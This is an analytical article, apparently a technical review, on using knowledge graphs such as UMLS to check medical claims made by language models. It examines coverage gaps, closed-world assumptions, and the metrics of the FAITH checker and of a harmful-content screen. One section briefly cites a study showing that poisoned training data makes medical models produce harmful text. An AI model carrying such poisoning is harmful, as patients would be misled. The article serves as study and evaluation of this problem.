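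Abstention also makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and the checker supports four and abstains on six. The answer scores 100% on the claims checked, but even if all four verdicts are right, the share of its claims that are true could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. An answer with all ten claims checked and nine supported would score only 90%, although far more of its claims have support.

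The unchecked claims may also be wrong more often than the checked ones. Common drugs and diseases are more likely to be in the graph than rare, new or invented ones, and language models may make more mistakes about unfamiliar subjects. A good score on the four checked claims is therefore a poor guide to the other six.

A checker should therefore report a count with the score, such as "4 of 10 checked, 4 supported". The share of claims checked only approximates coverage, which a checker cannot measure for a single answer because it does not know which claims are true. The share can also overstate coverage, since FAITH, for example, scores any claim whose two terms it can match, even if the graph has no edge between them.

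A checker is also more useful if it gives the reason for each abstention. A reader who sees "no entry for this drug" can check the name, while one who sees "no recorded link between these conditions" can search for evidence. Some test collections allow more than two verdicts. *MedFact* (2025), a set of 7,409 Chinese-language claims with evidence from the web, has the labels "supported", "partially supported", "refuted", "uncertain" and "not applicable". A developer can use such a collection to test whether a checker abstains at the right times, which is impossible if every claim is labelled either true or false.

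### Closed-world assumptions in benchmarks

The closed-world assumption can also affect tests that compare models. Yang, Lin and Zhang studied programs that predict missing facts in a graph. One question asked which sports were part of the 1956 Summer Olympics. The answer key contained only swimming and sailing, and the program ranked four other sports above them, all correct but missing from the graph. Adding the missing sports to the key raised the program's score from 20% to 82% on a measure that rewards ranking correct answers highly. The researchers also showed that a stronger program can score lower than a weaker one on such a test, because the stronger one finds more true answers that the key lacks.

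A medical example is the Medical Knowledge Judgment dataset, which Li, Wang and colleagues built from UMLS in *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025). It contains 3,000 short statements for language models to judge. To create the true statements, the researchers took medical terms from existing question collections, retrieved the UMLS facts about those terms, and turned the facts into sentences.

For each true statement, they made three false ones by replacing the object with a random concept of the same broad type. If the new triple was among the facts they had extracted, which happened less than 1% of the time, they chose another concept.

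That figure does not show how many "false" statements are actually true. The extracted facts are only a small part of UMLS, which itself does not contain every medical fact. Human experts reviewed the sentence templates, but Li and colleagues do not report a similar review of the false statements.

Two of the "false" statements show the difference. The claim that a multivitamin tablet contains Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, is safe to label false because a product has a fixed list of ingredients. The claim that codeine is contraindicated in deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein) is probably also false, but the missing triple is much weaker evidence here because lists of contraindications are often incomplete.

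Random replacement probably keeps the number of wrong labels small. If a drug has 30 side effects that are missing from the extracted facts, and the replacement comes from a list of 3,000 symptoms, the chance of picking one of those side effects is 1%. If 1% of the "false" statements were true, a perfect model would still score 99.25%. These wrong labels matter little for a weak model, but they could account for most of a very strong model's apparent mistakes.

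A larger concern is that a model would do very well on this test if it answered "false" whenever its search found no matching fact. The same model would wrongly reject many true claims in a patient's conversation with a chatbot. Three-quarters of the test's statements are labeled "false", so a model that always answered "false" would score 75%, which is higher than the Llama 3 models' average of 68%. When Li and colleagues let models search the extracted facts before answering, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by almost 12 points to 96.5%, but those same facts had determined the labels.

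## What medical knowledge does UMLS lack?

UMLS has names for most diseases, drugs and procedures, but it records far fewer facts about how they affect one another. Most of its links sort concepts into categories or connect different names for the same thing. Only a small share describe treatments, symptoms and causes, the links most needed for checking medical claims.

### Why papers give different totals

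The National Library of Medicine (NLM) publishes a spring release of UMLS, labelled AA, and an autumn release, labelled AB. The release of 4 May 2026 has 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026). Researchers often give quite different figures. Zhou and colleagues (2025) report 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million relationships, while Li and colleagues (2025) report over 3.8 million concepts and 78 million relationships.

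The number of concepts depends on the release.

| Release | Concepts | Names | Source vocabularies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018AB | 3.82 million | 14.0 million | 207 |
| 2019AA | 3.85 million | 14.6 million | 210 |
| 2022AA | 4.55 million | 16.9 million | 222 |
| 2023AA | 3.31 million | 15.7 million | 185 |
| 2025AA | 3.45 million | 17.1 million | 190 |
| 2026AA | 3.53 million | 18.1 million | 195 |

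Zhou and colleagues used 2025AA, and their figure agrees with the official count (NLM, 2025). Li and colleagues' figure fits much older releases (NLM, 2018; Wilder, 2019, *UMLS 2019AA Release Available*), so they may have copied it from earlier work. Other papers' totals also don't match the current data. Remy and colleagues used 2023AA but put UMLS at over 3.7 million concepts. *Knowledge grounded medical dialogue generation using augmented graphs* (Varshney, Zafar and colleagues, 2023) puts it at over 1 million.

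The largest change in the table is a loss of 1.24 million concepts between the NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS® 2022AA Release Available* (2022) and its *UMLS® 2023AA Release Available* (2023). In 2023, NLM changed its rule for including organisms from a large catalogue of species to leave out entries whose lineage has no formally named species. The number of names fell by about 1.2 million, so the lost concepts had roughly one name each, as obscure microbes might. The loss probably has very little effect on checking claims about drugs.

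The number of relationships also depends on how they are counted. NLM's *2008AB MEDCIN Source Information* (2008) explains that the relation table has a row for each direction of every relationship. For example, "metformin may treat type 2 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes may be treated by metformin" are separate rows for the same fact. A paper that counts rows will therefore report twice as many relationships as one that counts facts.

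Counting links in both directions would still not explain the whole difference between 23 million and 78 million. Sibling links, which join concepts that share a parent category, may explain part of it. A category with *n* members has *n* parent links but *n*(*n* − 1)/2 sibling links, so 100 members have 100 parent links and 4,950 sibling links. Some copies of the table may leave out the sibling links, because a program can work them out from the parent links. The user pankajrajdeo's description of one copy on the data-sharing site Hugging Face gives ten examples of relation labels, and "sibling" is not among them.

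The totals can also depend on a developer's choices. In the 2024AB release, only 42% of the names came from vocabularies with no restrictions beyond the standard licence (NLM, 2024). About 14% of all names were obsolete or marked for suppression, and a developer may keep or remove them.

### What the links record

NLM publishes separate statistics for each source vocabulary, and two sets show where clinical links come from. *MEDCIN (MEDCIN)* covers a vocabulary that doctors use to write up patient records, and *MED-RT (Medication Reference Terminology)* covers a drug vocabulary from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The table counts each link in one direction only.

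| What the link records | Label | Vocabulary | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | is a (child to parent) | MEDCIN | 398,002 |
| Body site | has finding site | MEDCIN | 117,984 |
| Left or right side | has laterality | MEDCIN | 101,755 |
| Unspecified association | associated with | MEDCIN | 47,436 |
| Treatment | may treat | MED-RT | 14,779 |
| Danger in a disease | contraindicated with disease | MED-RT | 11,322 |
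| Causative agent | has causative agent | MEDCIN | 4,748 |
| Prevention | may prevent | MED-RT | 2,620 |
| Other cause | due to | MEDCIN | 901 |
| Diagnosis | may diagnose | MED-RT | 157 |

For every link about causes, MEDCIN has 70 about categories and 18 about whether something is on the left or the right. Causal links were also relatively scarce in 2008, when MEDCIN had 665 "has causative agent" links and 40 "due to" links.

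MED-RT has 28,721 links for treatment, prevention and contraindication. If Zhou and colleagues counted each relationship once in their total of 23 million, these links are about one in every 800. The Gene Ontology, which describes what genes and their products do, has no treatment facts, but it adds 151,834 synonym rows and 68,753 parent-child links, according to NLM.

NLM's *SNOMEDCT US* reports that SNOMED CT, the large clinical vocabulary inside UMLS, has approximately 903,000 links among more than 300,000 concepts. That is only about three links per concept, and many of those lead to a parent category. Such links contain facts like one of the true statements in Li and colleagues' test, that the gastrointestinal tract is the primary site of "extrahepatic bile duct tubular adenoma", a benign tumour of the bile duct. This mostly repeats what the tumour's name implies, and few patients would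 ask about it.

### Missing names and missing facts

Missing concepts and missing links both reduce coverage. Let *a* be the share of true claims for which both concepts exist, and let *b* be the share of those claims for which the graph also has the right link. Coverage is then

*c* = *a* × *b*.

Suppose UMLS contains the concepts needed for 94% of medical facts and links the concepts in 30% of those facts. It then covers 28% of all the facts. Adding every missing concept would raise coverage to only 30%, assuming the new concepts were linked as often as the old ones. Doubling the share of facts with a link would raise it to 56%. A study that reports how many terms it matched to UMLS has measured only whether UMLS contains the concepts.

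The growth of UMLS mostly affects the first factor too. All five vocabularies that NLM added in the 2026AA release are translations, two of a vocabulary for laboratory tests and three of a vocabulary for side effects. They add new names for existing concepts, not new facts about them. A checker can't easily use written definitions instead, because only 5% of clinical concepts in large collections such as UMLS have one written by a person, according to Remy and colleagues.

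**Patients' own wording.** Varshney and colleagues used UMLS to help a chatbot answer patients' questions. They ran QuickUMLS on about 260,000 English consultations between patients and doctors, then trained a second model to find medical terms that QuickUMLS had missed. They added these terms to their graph because UMLS lacked much of the information in the conversations. QuickUMLS matches spellings, so it may have missed some terms that UMLS contains under another name, and the additions therefore do not measure the size of the gap.

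MED-RT's "may treat" links cover only medicines, so they leave out surgery, physiotherapy and psychotherapy. According to NLM's guide to MED-RT, the diseases in those links come from MeSH, a vocabulary designed for indexing medical articles. SNOMED CT divides many diseases into finer subtypes. If a claim concerns a subtype that MeSH doesn't list, the checker has to use a link for the broader disease, but a drug that treats the disease in general may not suit the subtype.

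**Symptoms.** SNOMED CT's links form logical definitions, so they record what is true of every case of a disease. Only some people with bronchiectasis have a dry cough, so it cannot be part of the definition. MEDCIN has a label for findings that define a disease, "has definitional manifestation", but uses it once. NLM counts 39,672 synonym rows and 21,777 parent-child links in UMLS for the Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and abnormalities. Such links can show that a dry cough is a kind of cough, but not which diseases cause one.

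The NCI Thesaurus, from the US National Cancer Institute, has a more suitable label, *Disease_May_Have_Finding*. CISMeF, a French hospital's catalogue of medical terms, defines it as a relation for signs and symptoms that occur in only some cases of a disease. But the thesaurus focuses on cancer, so it is less likely to have such links for bronchiectasis.

Some researchers have made their own links between diseases and symptoms from patients' records. Columbia University's *Disease-Symptom Knowledge Database* covers the 150 diseases that appeared most often in one New York hospital's discharge summaries from 2004. A program found the diseases and symptoms in the summaries and gave them UMLS codes, and the researchers used statistics to find which ones tended to occur together. These links are only associations, so a listed "symptom" could be a side effect of the treatment or a sign of a second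 illness.

**Rare diseases.** *SNOMED CT April 2026 International Edition* (SNOMED International, 2026) described continuing work with Orphanet, a catalogue of rare diseases, to update SNOMED CT's rare disease concepts. UMLS probably covers the names of these diseases more completely than the facts about them. Li and colleagues found that language models were markedly less accurate on rare conditions than on common ones. Those models are now old, but if newer models show the same pattern, UMLS will be least complete where models make the most mistakes.

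**Other languages.** In 2024AB, 62% of the names in UMLS were English and 12% were Spanish. The rest were spread very unevenly across 26 other languages.

| Language | Names | Most concepts that could have a name |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10,378,059 | all |
| Spanish | 1,927,045 | 56% |
| German | 278,902 | 8% |
| Arabic | 117,113 | 3.4% |
| Chinese | 89,731 | 2.6% |
| Danish | 723 | 0.02% |
| Hebrew | 485 | 0.01% |

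The last column divides the number of names in each language by the 3,426,877 concepts in that release. The true share of concepts with a name in a language is lower if some concepts have several names. Hindi had no names. Arabic and Lithuanian each had 117,113, probably because each had only one source, a translation of the same vocabulary of side effects.

This gap affects only names. Links in UMLS connect concepts, so once a checker has matched the terms in a Danish claim to concepts, it can use the same facts as it would for an English claim. A developer could therefore translate claims into English before matching their terms, although a mistranslated term would lead to the wrong concept.

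### How long new knowledge takes to arrive

A new fact has to enter a source vocabulary before it can enter UMLS. SNOMED CT content goes through an extra step because UMLS takes it from the US edition, which NLM builds from the international edition each March and September. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Managed Service* (2025) shows that the September 2025 US edition used the international edition from July. UMLS 2025AB was available in November, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *UMLS 2025AB Release Available* (2025).

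If 2025AB included the September edition, a concept from the July international edition reached UMLS in about four months. A concept that first appeared in August would have been too late for the September edition, so it would have been included in the March 2026 edition and reached UMLS in May 2026, after about nine months. Neither figure includes the time it took to add the concept to SNOMED CT.

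That earlier stage can take much longer, as the code for type 2 diabetes in remission shows. An international group of diabetes specialists agreed on a definition of remission in 2021. The code for it, E11.A, took effect in the American version of the International Classification of Diseases about four years later, on 1 October 2025. Medplum (2026), a company that provides software for health records, lists E11.A among the new codes in UMLS 2026AA, which came out seven months after that. The code may already have been in the November release, so it took at most seven months to reach UMLS.

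The new code also adds very little knowledge. It places remission within the classification of type 2 diabetes, but the classification does not record how patients achieve it. If a chatbot correctly states that losing a lot of weight can put type 2 diabetes into remission, a checker may now find a concept for remission but still no link to weight loss.

UMLS does not take in new clinical guidelines directly, because they are not among its source vocabularies. MED-RT's links come from the US Food and Drug Administration's drug labelling, NLM and MED-RT's own specialists. Even if these specialists follow a guideline, a "may treat" link cannot record how strongly the guideline recommends a drug. For example, UMLS contains the triple (reserpine, may treat, hypertensive disease). Reserpine lowers blood pressure, but doctors rarely prescribe it today and guidelines recommend other drugs first.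 An exact lookup would accept "reserpine treats high blood pressure" as readily as the same claim about a standard drug.

Developers can add a further delay by keeping an old release. Remy and colleagues used the 2020AB release for their 2022 model and moved to 2023AA for the next one, partly to include knowledge about COVID-19. Anyone still running a version of scispaCy that came with a 2020 release of UMLS is working with a six-year-old set of concepts.

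An update can also remove information. The 2026AA release no longer includes the hierarchy of HCPCS, a set of American billing codes for medical services and supplies, so a checker that relied on those category links would lose them. SNOMED International withdrew its concept for herbal medicine products in April 2026 because the definition varies between countries. NLM publishes files of the concepts and relationships it has dropped since 2004, which developers can use to check whether a missing link was once in UMLS.

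### Looking up cataract

Cataract, a clouding of the lens of the eye, is common and has a well-established treatment. One of the patients in Varshney and colleagues' collection asked whether metal shavings in the eye could lead to dry eyes and cataract. The researchers list three triples that they obtained from UMLS for this question:

- (cataract, co-occurs with, blurring of vision)
- (cataract, co-occurs with, dry eyes)
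- (cataract, evaluation of, cornea)

The first triple matches a real symptom, although "co-occurs with" is a vague label for it. The second joins two conditions that many older people have, but dry eyes are not a typical symptom of cataract. The third makes no medical sense, because a cataract affects the lens, not the cornea.

The triples may record only that diseases in general can co-occur with symptoms, because the labels "co-occurs with" and "evaluation of" both belong to the Semantic Network, which Varshney and colleagues used together with the Metathesaurus. Building a graph this way adds many links between diseases and symptoms, but they are not evidence about any particular disease.

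The doctor's reply to the patient better shows what a checker would need. The doctor wrote that cataracts can result from age or injury and can blur vision, and that surgeons treat those that noticeably affect sight by replacing the clouded lens with an artificial one. Clinical guidelines likewise recommend surgery, depending largely on how much the cataract interferes with the patient's life.

| Claim | What UMLS can offer | What is missing |
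|---|---|---|
| Cataract can blur vision | The "co-occurs with" triple | A link that identifies blurred vision as a symptom |
| Cataract can result from age or injury | Separate concepts for age-related and traumatic cataract | A cause recorded for cataract in general |
| Surgery treats cataract | Concepts for the operation, with links to the body part | A "may treat" link, since MED-RT covers only medicines |
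| Surgery depends on the effect on the patient's life | Nothing suitable | A way to attach a condition to a triple |

The patient's question was about injury, and none of the three triples covers injury. A checker could still find support through the concept for traumatic cataract, but only if it searched the subtypes of cataract as well as the general concept. For surgery, it might find that cataract extraction is an operation on the lens and that cataract is a disease of the lens. A path through "lens" would connect the two, but it would also connect cataract to lens operations that do not treat it.

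## What have experiments shown about gaps in the graph?

Gaps cause serious problems when a checker treats every missing fact as an error, but much smaller ones when it only ranks answers. Alber and colleagues found that their checker flagged nearly every passage, harmless or not, when it used UMLS, because UMLS lacked so many clinical facts. Zhou and colleagues found that FAITH ranked language models in the same order with three different graphs. Both results are probably right, because ranking requires a much less complete graph than judging whether each claim is true.

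### A screen that flags whatever it cannot find

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* is mainly about security. Alber and colleagues showed that a small amount of medical misinformation in a model's training data makes the model more likely to produce harmful text. They also built a screen to catch that text, and their tests show how gaps in a graph can worsen the screen's performance.

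The screen first prompts GPT-4 to rewrite a passage as triples, favoring a few reliable ones over many doubtful ones and leaving out terms as vague as "a medication". An embedding model, MedCPT, then finds the closest concepts and relation in the BIOS graph. MedCPT was trained on the articles that people clicked on after searching PubMed, a database of medical papers, so it can match "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". The screen passes the claim if BIOS contains the triple that these matches form, and otherwise flags the claim as harmful.

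Suppose a passage states that surgeons treat appendicitis by removing the appendix. GPT-4 might turn this into (appendicitis, treated by, appendectomy), and MedCPT might match "treated by" to the BIOS label "may be treated by". The claim passes only if BIOS links appendicitis directly to appendectomy with that label, so a path through other concepts does not count.

The screen treats a claim missing from the graph as false, which is the closed-world assumption, and then treats a false claim as harmful. Both steps can be wrong. In the second case, a passage that gives the wrong year for a drug's discovery is false but would hurt nobody. The screen reverses its verdict for negated claims.

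*BIOS* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes an "algorithmically generated" graph with millions of concepts and triples, drawn from PubMed's papers and abstracts. Alber and colleagues removed the synonyms, since MedCPT could match those by meaning, and kept 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. Their version has less than 1% as many concepts as UMLS, but it includes facts labelled "may treat", "may cause", "has adverse effect" and "may be diagnosed by", which UMLS mostly lacks.

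### Replacing BIOS with UMLS

Alber and colleagues then ran the screen with UMLS instead of BIOS. The positive class is harmful content, so rejecting a correct claim lowers precision and missing a harmful one lowers recall.

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, BIOS | 0.803 | 0.919 | 0.781 | 0.857 |
| Passages, UMLS | 0.721 | 0.945 | 0.699 | 0.818 |
| Triples, BIOS | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.724 | 0.805 |
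| Triples, UMLS | 0.551 | 0.919 | 0.548 | 0.689 |

On whole passages, UMLS looks only slightly worse. Its F1 is 0.04 lower, though it caught more of the harmful passages. Understanding what went wrong requires knowing how many passages were harmful. Alber and colleagues' tables don't include that number, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

Let π be the share of passages that are harmful, *P* the precision, *R* the recall and *A* the accuracy. The screen makes two kinds of mistake. It misses a share π(1 − *R*) of all passages, and it wrongly flags a share π*R*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together these make up the error rate, 1 − *A*, so

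π = (1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*].

This gives 0.219 / (0.081 + 0.2255) = 0.715 for BIOS and 0.301 / (0.055 + 0.3657) = 0.715 for UMLS, so about 71.5% of the passages were harmful. The two results should match if both graphs were tested on the same passages.

The next table shows results calculated from this share for 1,000 passages, 715 of them harmful and 285 harmless. The last row is for a program that flags every passage without reading it.

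| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen with BIOS | 657 | 58 | 161 | 124 (44%) | 0.857 |
| Screen with UMLS | 676 | 39 | 262 | 23 (8%) | 0.818 |
| Flag everything | 715 | 0 | 285 | 0 | 0.834 |

The screen with UMLS had a lower F1 and lower accuracy (69.9% against 71.5%) than the program that flags everything. Its recall was high because it flagged 94% of all passages. Of the passages it flagged, 72.1% were harmful, compared with 71.5% of all passages.

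Of the 62 passages that the UMLS screen cleared, 39 (63%) were harmful. With BIOS, the share fell to 32%, which is still too high for a reliable safety screen.

Harmful passages would also be much rarer in ordinary use than in this test. If 5% of passages were harmful and the screen's recall and specificity stayed the same, the BIOS version would flag about 580 of every 1,000 passages, and 46 of those would actually be harmful. Its precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.08. The UMLS version would flag about 920, with a precision of 0.05, the same as flagging passages at random.

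### What the figures for single triples add

The same calculation for single triples implies that 70% were harmful in the BIOS test but only 54% in the UMLS test, so the two rows do not describe the same set of triples. The UMLS row is the exception, since every other BIOS test on triples that GPT-4 extracted also implies 70%. GPT-4 may have extracted the triples again for the UMLS run, or the researchers may have used a different sample.

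Precision fell from 0.797 to 0.551, but precision depends on the base rate. If 70% of the UMLS triples had been harmful too, precision for UMLS would have been about 0.71. More than half of the fall therefore comes from the different mix of triples rather than from the graph.

Specificity, the share of harmless triples that the screen cleared, does not depend on the mix in this way, so it gives a fairer comparison. The figures imply a specificity of about 52% with BIOS and about 10% with UMLS. The UMLS figure is close to the share of true, harmless relationships that Alber and colleagues say UMLS captured, about 11%. These percentages are the study's closest measure of coverage, although they also include mistakes in extraction and matching.

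Besides having gaps, UMLS hardly helped the screen separate harmless triples from harmful ones. With UMLS, the screen accepted about 10% of harmless triples and 8% of harmful ones, compared with 52% and 19% with BIOS. If a developer had abstained on every triple that wasn't accepted, the gaps would have caused no false rejections, but acceptance with UMLS would still have been very weak evidence that a triple was harmless.

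UMLS probably performed worse because of the passages' subject matter. Alber and colleagues assessed how harmful their models were by having them continue phrases that combined a medical concept with a word such as "symptoms", "risks", "treatment" or "diagnosis". If the passages for the screen came from the same prompts, as seems likely, most of the claims concerned the relations that UMLS records least. UMLS might have done far better on claims about which organ a disease affects.

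### Can UMLS connect appendicitis to appendectomy?

Alber and colleagues write that UMLS has "detrimentally few" relationships other than synonyms. For example, they say that no chain of links leads from appendicitis to appendectomy. UMLS has more than 23 million relationships, so their claim is worth checking.

SNOMED CT, one of the vocabularies inside UMLS, appears to provide a route. It records the appendix as the site of appendicitis, according to Find-A-Code's *Appendicitis 74400008*. It also records the appendix as the site of one kind of appendectomy, according to Find-A-Code's *Incidental appendectomy 82730006*. Another operation on the appendix still has the same sort of link in SNOMED CT data from May 2026, as HealthAssure's *Inversion appendicectomy* shows. The National Library of Medicine copies SNOMED CT's relationships into the UMLS relation table. The 2026AA release should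 therefore contain a route of two steps:

(appendicitis, has finding site, appendix), (appendix, is procedure site of, incidental appendectomy).

Both the disease and the operation entered SNOMED CT in 2002, so the route probably existed when Alber and colleagues ran their tests. Taken literally, their statement seems wrong, unless they removed such links when they prepared the graph.

But this path does not fill the gap in UMLS, because it records only that the disease and the operation both involve the appendix. In an incidental appendectomy, a surgeon removes the appendix, usually a healthy one, while operating for another reason. It is one of the few appendectomies that do not treat appendicitis, yet the path connects it to the disease as closely as it would connect an emergency appendectomy. The link through the lens between cataract and lens operations has the same fault.

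So Alber and colleagues are right that their screen needs a single triple with a label such as "may be treated by", and a shared body part can't replace that triple.

### Gaps are not the only cause of false flags

With BIOS, the screen still flagged more than half of the harmless passages. Other results in the same tables suggest that extraction and matching, rather than facts missing from BIOS, caused many of these mistakes.

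One row, labelled "Manual", probably covers triples that people extracted in place of GPT-4. Its F1 for passages is 0.865, hardly higher than GPT-4's 0.857. But the derived share of harmless passages that the screen cleared is much higher, at about 78% compared with 44% when GPT-4 did the extraction. For single triples the gain is smaller, from 52% to 68%. The passage comparison is rough, because only half of the passages in the manual test were harmful and the two tests evidently used different passages. Even so, better extraction might remove many false flags without any additions to the graph.

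The embedding model also matters. Alber and colleagues kept BIOS but replaced MedCPT with BioClinicalBERT, trained on hospital notes, and then with the original BERT, trained on general text.

| Embedding model | F1 for passages | Harmless passages cleared (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| MedCPT | 0.857 | 44% |
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.825 | 20% |
| BERT | 0.821 | 17% |

All three models are small by today's standards. With BioClinicalBERT and BERT, the screen failed to find facts that were in the graph, and someone who sees only the verdict can't tell such a failure from a gap. Alber and colleagues suspect that these two weaker models matched terms more by loose similarity of spelling than by meaning.

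A stricter matching rule also caused gaps in the graph to get more true claims flagged. Under this rule, the screen ignores approximate matches whenever it finds an exact one for the concept or relation. It caught 81% of harmful triples, up from 74%, but cleared only 52% of harmless ones, down from about 63%. Looser matching had filled some gaps with similar facts, which helped both true and false claims pass. The researchers kept the stricter rule because it raised F1 from 0.779 to 0.804. However, 70% of the triples were harmful, so F1 gives little weight to the true claims that the screen no longer clears. Even with the rule, the screen's F1 is below the 0.824 that a program would get by flagging every triple.

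### A test that no gap could affect

Alber and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100,000 triples, in which the screen had a precision of 1.000, a recall of 0.988 and an F1 of 0.993. They took the true triples from the graph and made the false ones by shuffling the parts of true triples at random and keeping combinations that the graph did not contain.

Every true claim in the test came from the graph, so coverage was 100% by design and the test could not produce false rejections, the mistake that caused the most trouble in practice. The perfect precision shows that the screen can find a triple it has been given, but it doesn't measure how many medical facts BIOS contains.

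The same test would give any graph a high score, however many relationships it lacked. If someone took 100,000 triples from UMLS, shuffled half of them and ran the screen, nearly all of the unshuffled triples would pass, although UMLS supplied only about a tenth of the relationships in real passages. A graph that recorded only the body sites of diseases could score equally well.

The simulation counts a shuffled triple as harmful because the graph lacks it, and the screen rejects triples by the same rule. If shuffling produced a true fact that BIOS had missed, the screen would reject it and the test would count that rejection as a success. Random falsehoods are also easier to catch than plausible ones. The screen caught 98.8% of the shuffled triples but only 81.3% of the harmful triples in real passages.

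Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier work on checking facts with graphs often generated its test claims from the same graph that the checker used. Every term in those tests therefore has a match in the graph, unlike many of the terms in a chatbot's answer.

### GPT-4 in place of the graph

A language model might avoid the problem of gaps because it has no fixed list of facts. Alber and colleagues compared their screen with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 received each extracted triple without the passage it came from and had to reply "true" or "false" from what it had learned in training.

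GPT-4 was instructed to answer "false" if its training did not definitively cover a statement or if researchers still disagreed about it, which brought back the closed-world assumption. A true claim about a rare disease could therefore fail for the same reason as in the graph, because GPT-4 had no firm record of it. This should happen less often with GPT-4, since its training covers far more medicine than 416,302 triples do. But its "false" doesn't show whether it had reason to think a claim was wrong or was just unsure, and a reader would want to know which.

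Both methods in the comparison therefore counted uncertain claims as false. Both also relied on triples that GPT-4 extracted from the passage, so a triple that misstated the passage could cause either method to give a wrong verdict. Allowing GPT-4 to answer "unknown" would have better tested whether a language model can avoid the false rejections caused by gaps in the graph.

### FAITH with other graphs

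Zhou and colleagues tested whether FAITH still works with other graphs by repeating their main experiments with PrimeKG and with OGBL-biokg, a biomedical graph from a collection of machine-learning benchmarks. FAITH ranked the five language models in the same order each time, although its performance varied with the graph.

Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. FAITH's scores must reflect some real difference between the models, whether in accuracy or in how closely their wording resembles a medical textbook's.

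Alber and colleagues did not test PrimeKG or similar graphs because they considered them too focused on genomics and basic science to check clinical claims. If FAITH can rank language models with a graph that another team considered unsuitable, then ranking language models is an easy test for a graph to pass. Passing it doesn't show that PrimeKG contains the facts needed to judge a claim about a patient's treatment.

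### FAITH with a damaged graph

Zhou and colleagues also tested FAITH on damaged versions of UMLS. They deleted 20% of the edges at random, deleted 20% of the concepts along with their edges, or added random false edges amounting to 20%. They report that FAITH did worse after they deleted concepts or added false edges, but they do not list deleted edges among the causes of worse performance.

The three kinds of damage were not equally severe, so the results don't show that missing facts hardly matter. When concepts are deleted, an edge survives only if both of its ends do. If each concept has a 0.8 probability of surviving, the edge's probability is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

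| Damage to UMLS | Original edges left (derived) | Claims with both terms left (derived) | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of edges deleted | 80% | 100% | No drop mentioned |
| 20% of concepts deleted | 64% | 64% | Worse |
| 20% false edges added | 100%, plus about 4.6 million false ones | 100% | Worse |

Deleting concepts removed almost twice as many edges as deleting edges directly. It also made about a third of the claims unverifiable, so FAITH scored each answer on fewer claims.

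Unlike missing edges, which can lower the score of a true claim, false edges can raise the score of a false one. FAITH scores only the shortest path between two concepts, so a false shortcut can replace a longer, correct path. FAITH also uses the graph to work out which relations tend to occur together, and random edges make that pattern harder to detect.

### Why random deletion is a mild test

Deleting edges at random does not reproduce real gaps, which are systematic. UMLS lacks whole kinds of fact, such as most symptoms of diseases and most uses of surgery, because its source vocabularies never included them.

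When edges disappear at random, the graph often has a replacement. Suppose five separate two-step paths join a drug to a disease. Each survives the deletion of 20% of edges with a probability of 0.64, so the chance that at least one survives is

1 − (1 − 0.64)⁵ = 0.994.

Some facts also appear in more than one source vocabulary. If two vocabularies record the same fact, random deletion removes both copies only 4% of the time. In a systematic gap, however, every copy and every similar path is missing, because the same cause affects them all.

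The percentage of edges deleted, the usual measure of damage to a graph, can be badly misleading for drug treatment. The treatment, prevention and contraindication links in MED-RT, the drug vocabulary, make up only about 0.12% of the relationships in UMLS. Deleting 20% of all UMLS edges at random would leave about 80% of these treatment, prevention and contraindication links. Deleting only these links would count as about 160 times less damage, but a checker could no longer look up in MED-RT whether a drug treats, prevents or is contraindicated for any disease.

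Another, less flattering explanation for FAITH's tolerance is that Zhou and colleagues began with a graph that already had large gaps. If UMLS directly contains about 11% of the clinical facts in a set of answers, as it did in Alber and colleagues' test, then deleting a fifth of its edges lowers that only to about 9%. FAITH's scores must already have depended mostly on indirect paths, and a graph with millions of edges has many of those.

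A more demanding experiment would delete all the links of one type, such as "may treat", and count how many true claims about treatment fell below the cut-off. A developer could repeat this for symptoms, rare diseases, or everything added to the graph in the past two years. The average score over all answers might barely change even if the checker became useless for one subject.

### Why a graph can rank answers and still fail on single claims

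With UMLS, FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with clinicians' ratings, while Alber and colleagues' screen did worse than flagging everything. The two programs treat a missing fact differently. UMLS has no treatment link between appendectomy and appendicitis, so the screen flags as harmful the claim that appendectomy treats appendicitis. FAITH finds a path between the two through the appendix and gives the claim a low positive score. A false claim, such as that appendectomy treats migraine, would probably have a longer and less relevant path, and so a slightly lower score.

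A slight difference is no basis for a verdict on one claim, but it adds up over many. Take the earlier example, in which true claims score one standard deviation higher than false ones on average and the best cut-off judges 69% of single claims correctly. Now compare two answers with *n* claims each. All the claims in the better answer are true, and a share *f* of those in the worse one are false. If the scores follow a bell curve and vary independently, the better answer gets the higher average with a probability of

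Φ(*f* × √(*n*/2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The same formula works for two language models if *n* is the total number of claims from each model and *f* is the difference between their shares of false claims.

| Comparison | *n* | *f* | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, one with five false claims | 10 | 0.5 | 87% |
| Two answers, one with a single false claim | 10 | 0.1 | 59% |
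| Two models, 1,000 answers each | 10,000 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

The same weak scores can therefore rank models almost perfectly, rank very different answers fairly well, and do little better than chance when one answer contains a single error. This would explain why FAITH's ranking of the five models held when the graph was changed. A developer therefore cannot infer from such a ranking that the checker's individual verdicts are reliable.

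The calculation makes FAITH look more reliable than it is because it assumes that the errors are independent. Averaging cancels random errors, but gaps in UMLS cluster by subject. In an accurate answer about cataract surgery, nearly every claim may lack a direct link, so all the scores will be low, and averaging in more claims on the same subject would not correct this. A language model that answered many questions about surgery correctly could rank below a less accurate one that mostly discussed drugs.

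## Why can a verdict be wrong when the graph covers the subject?

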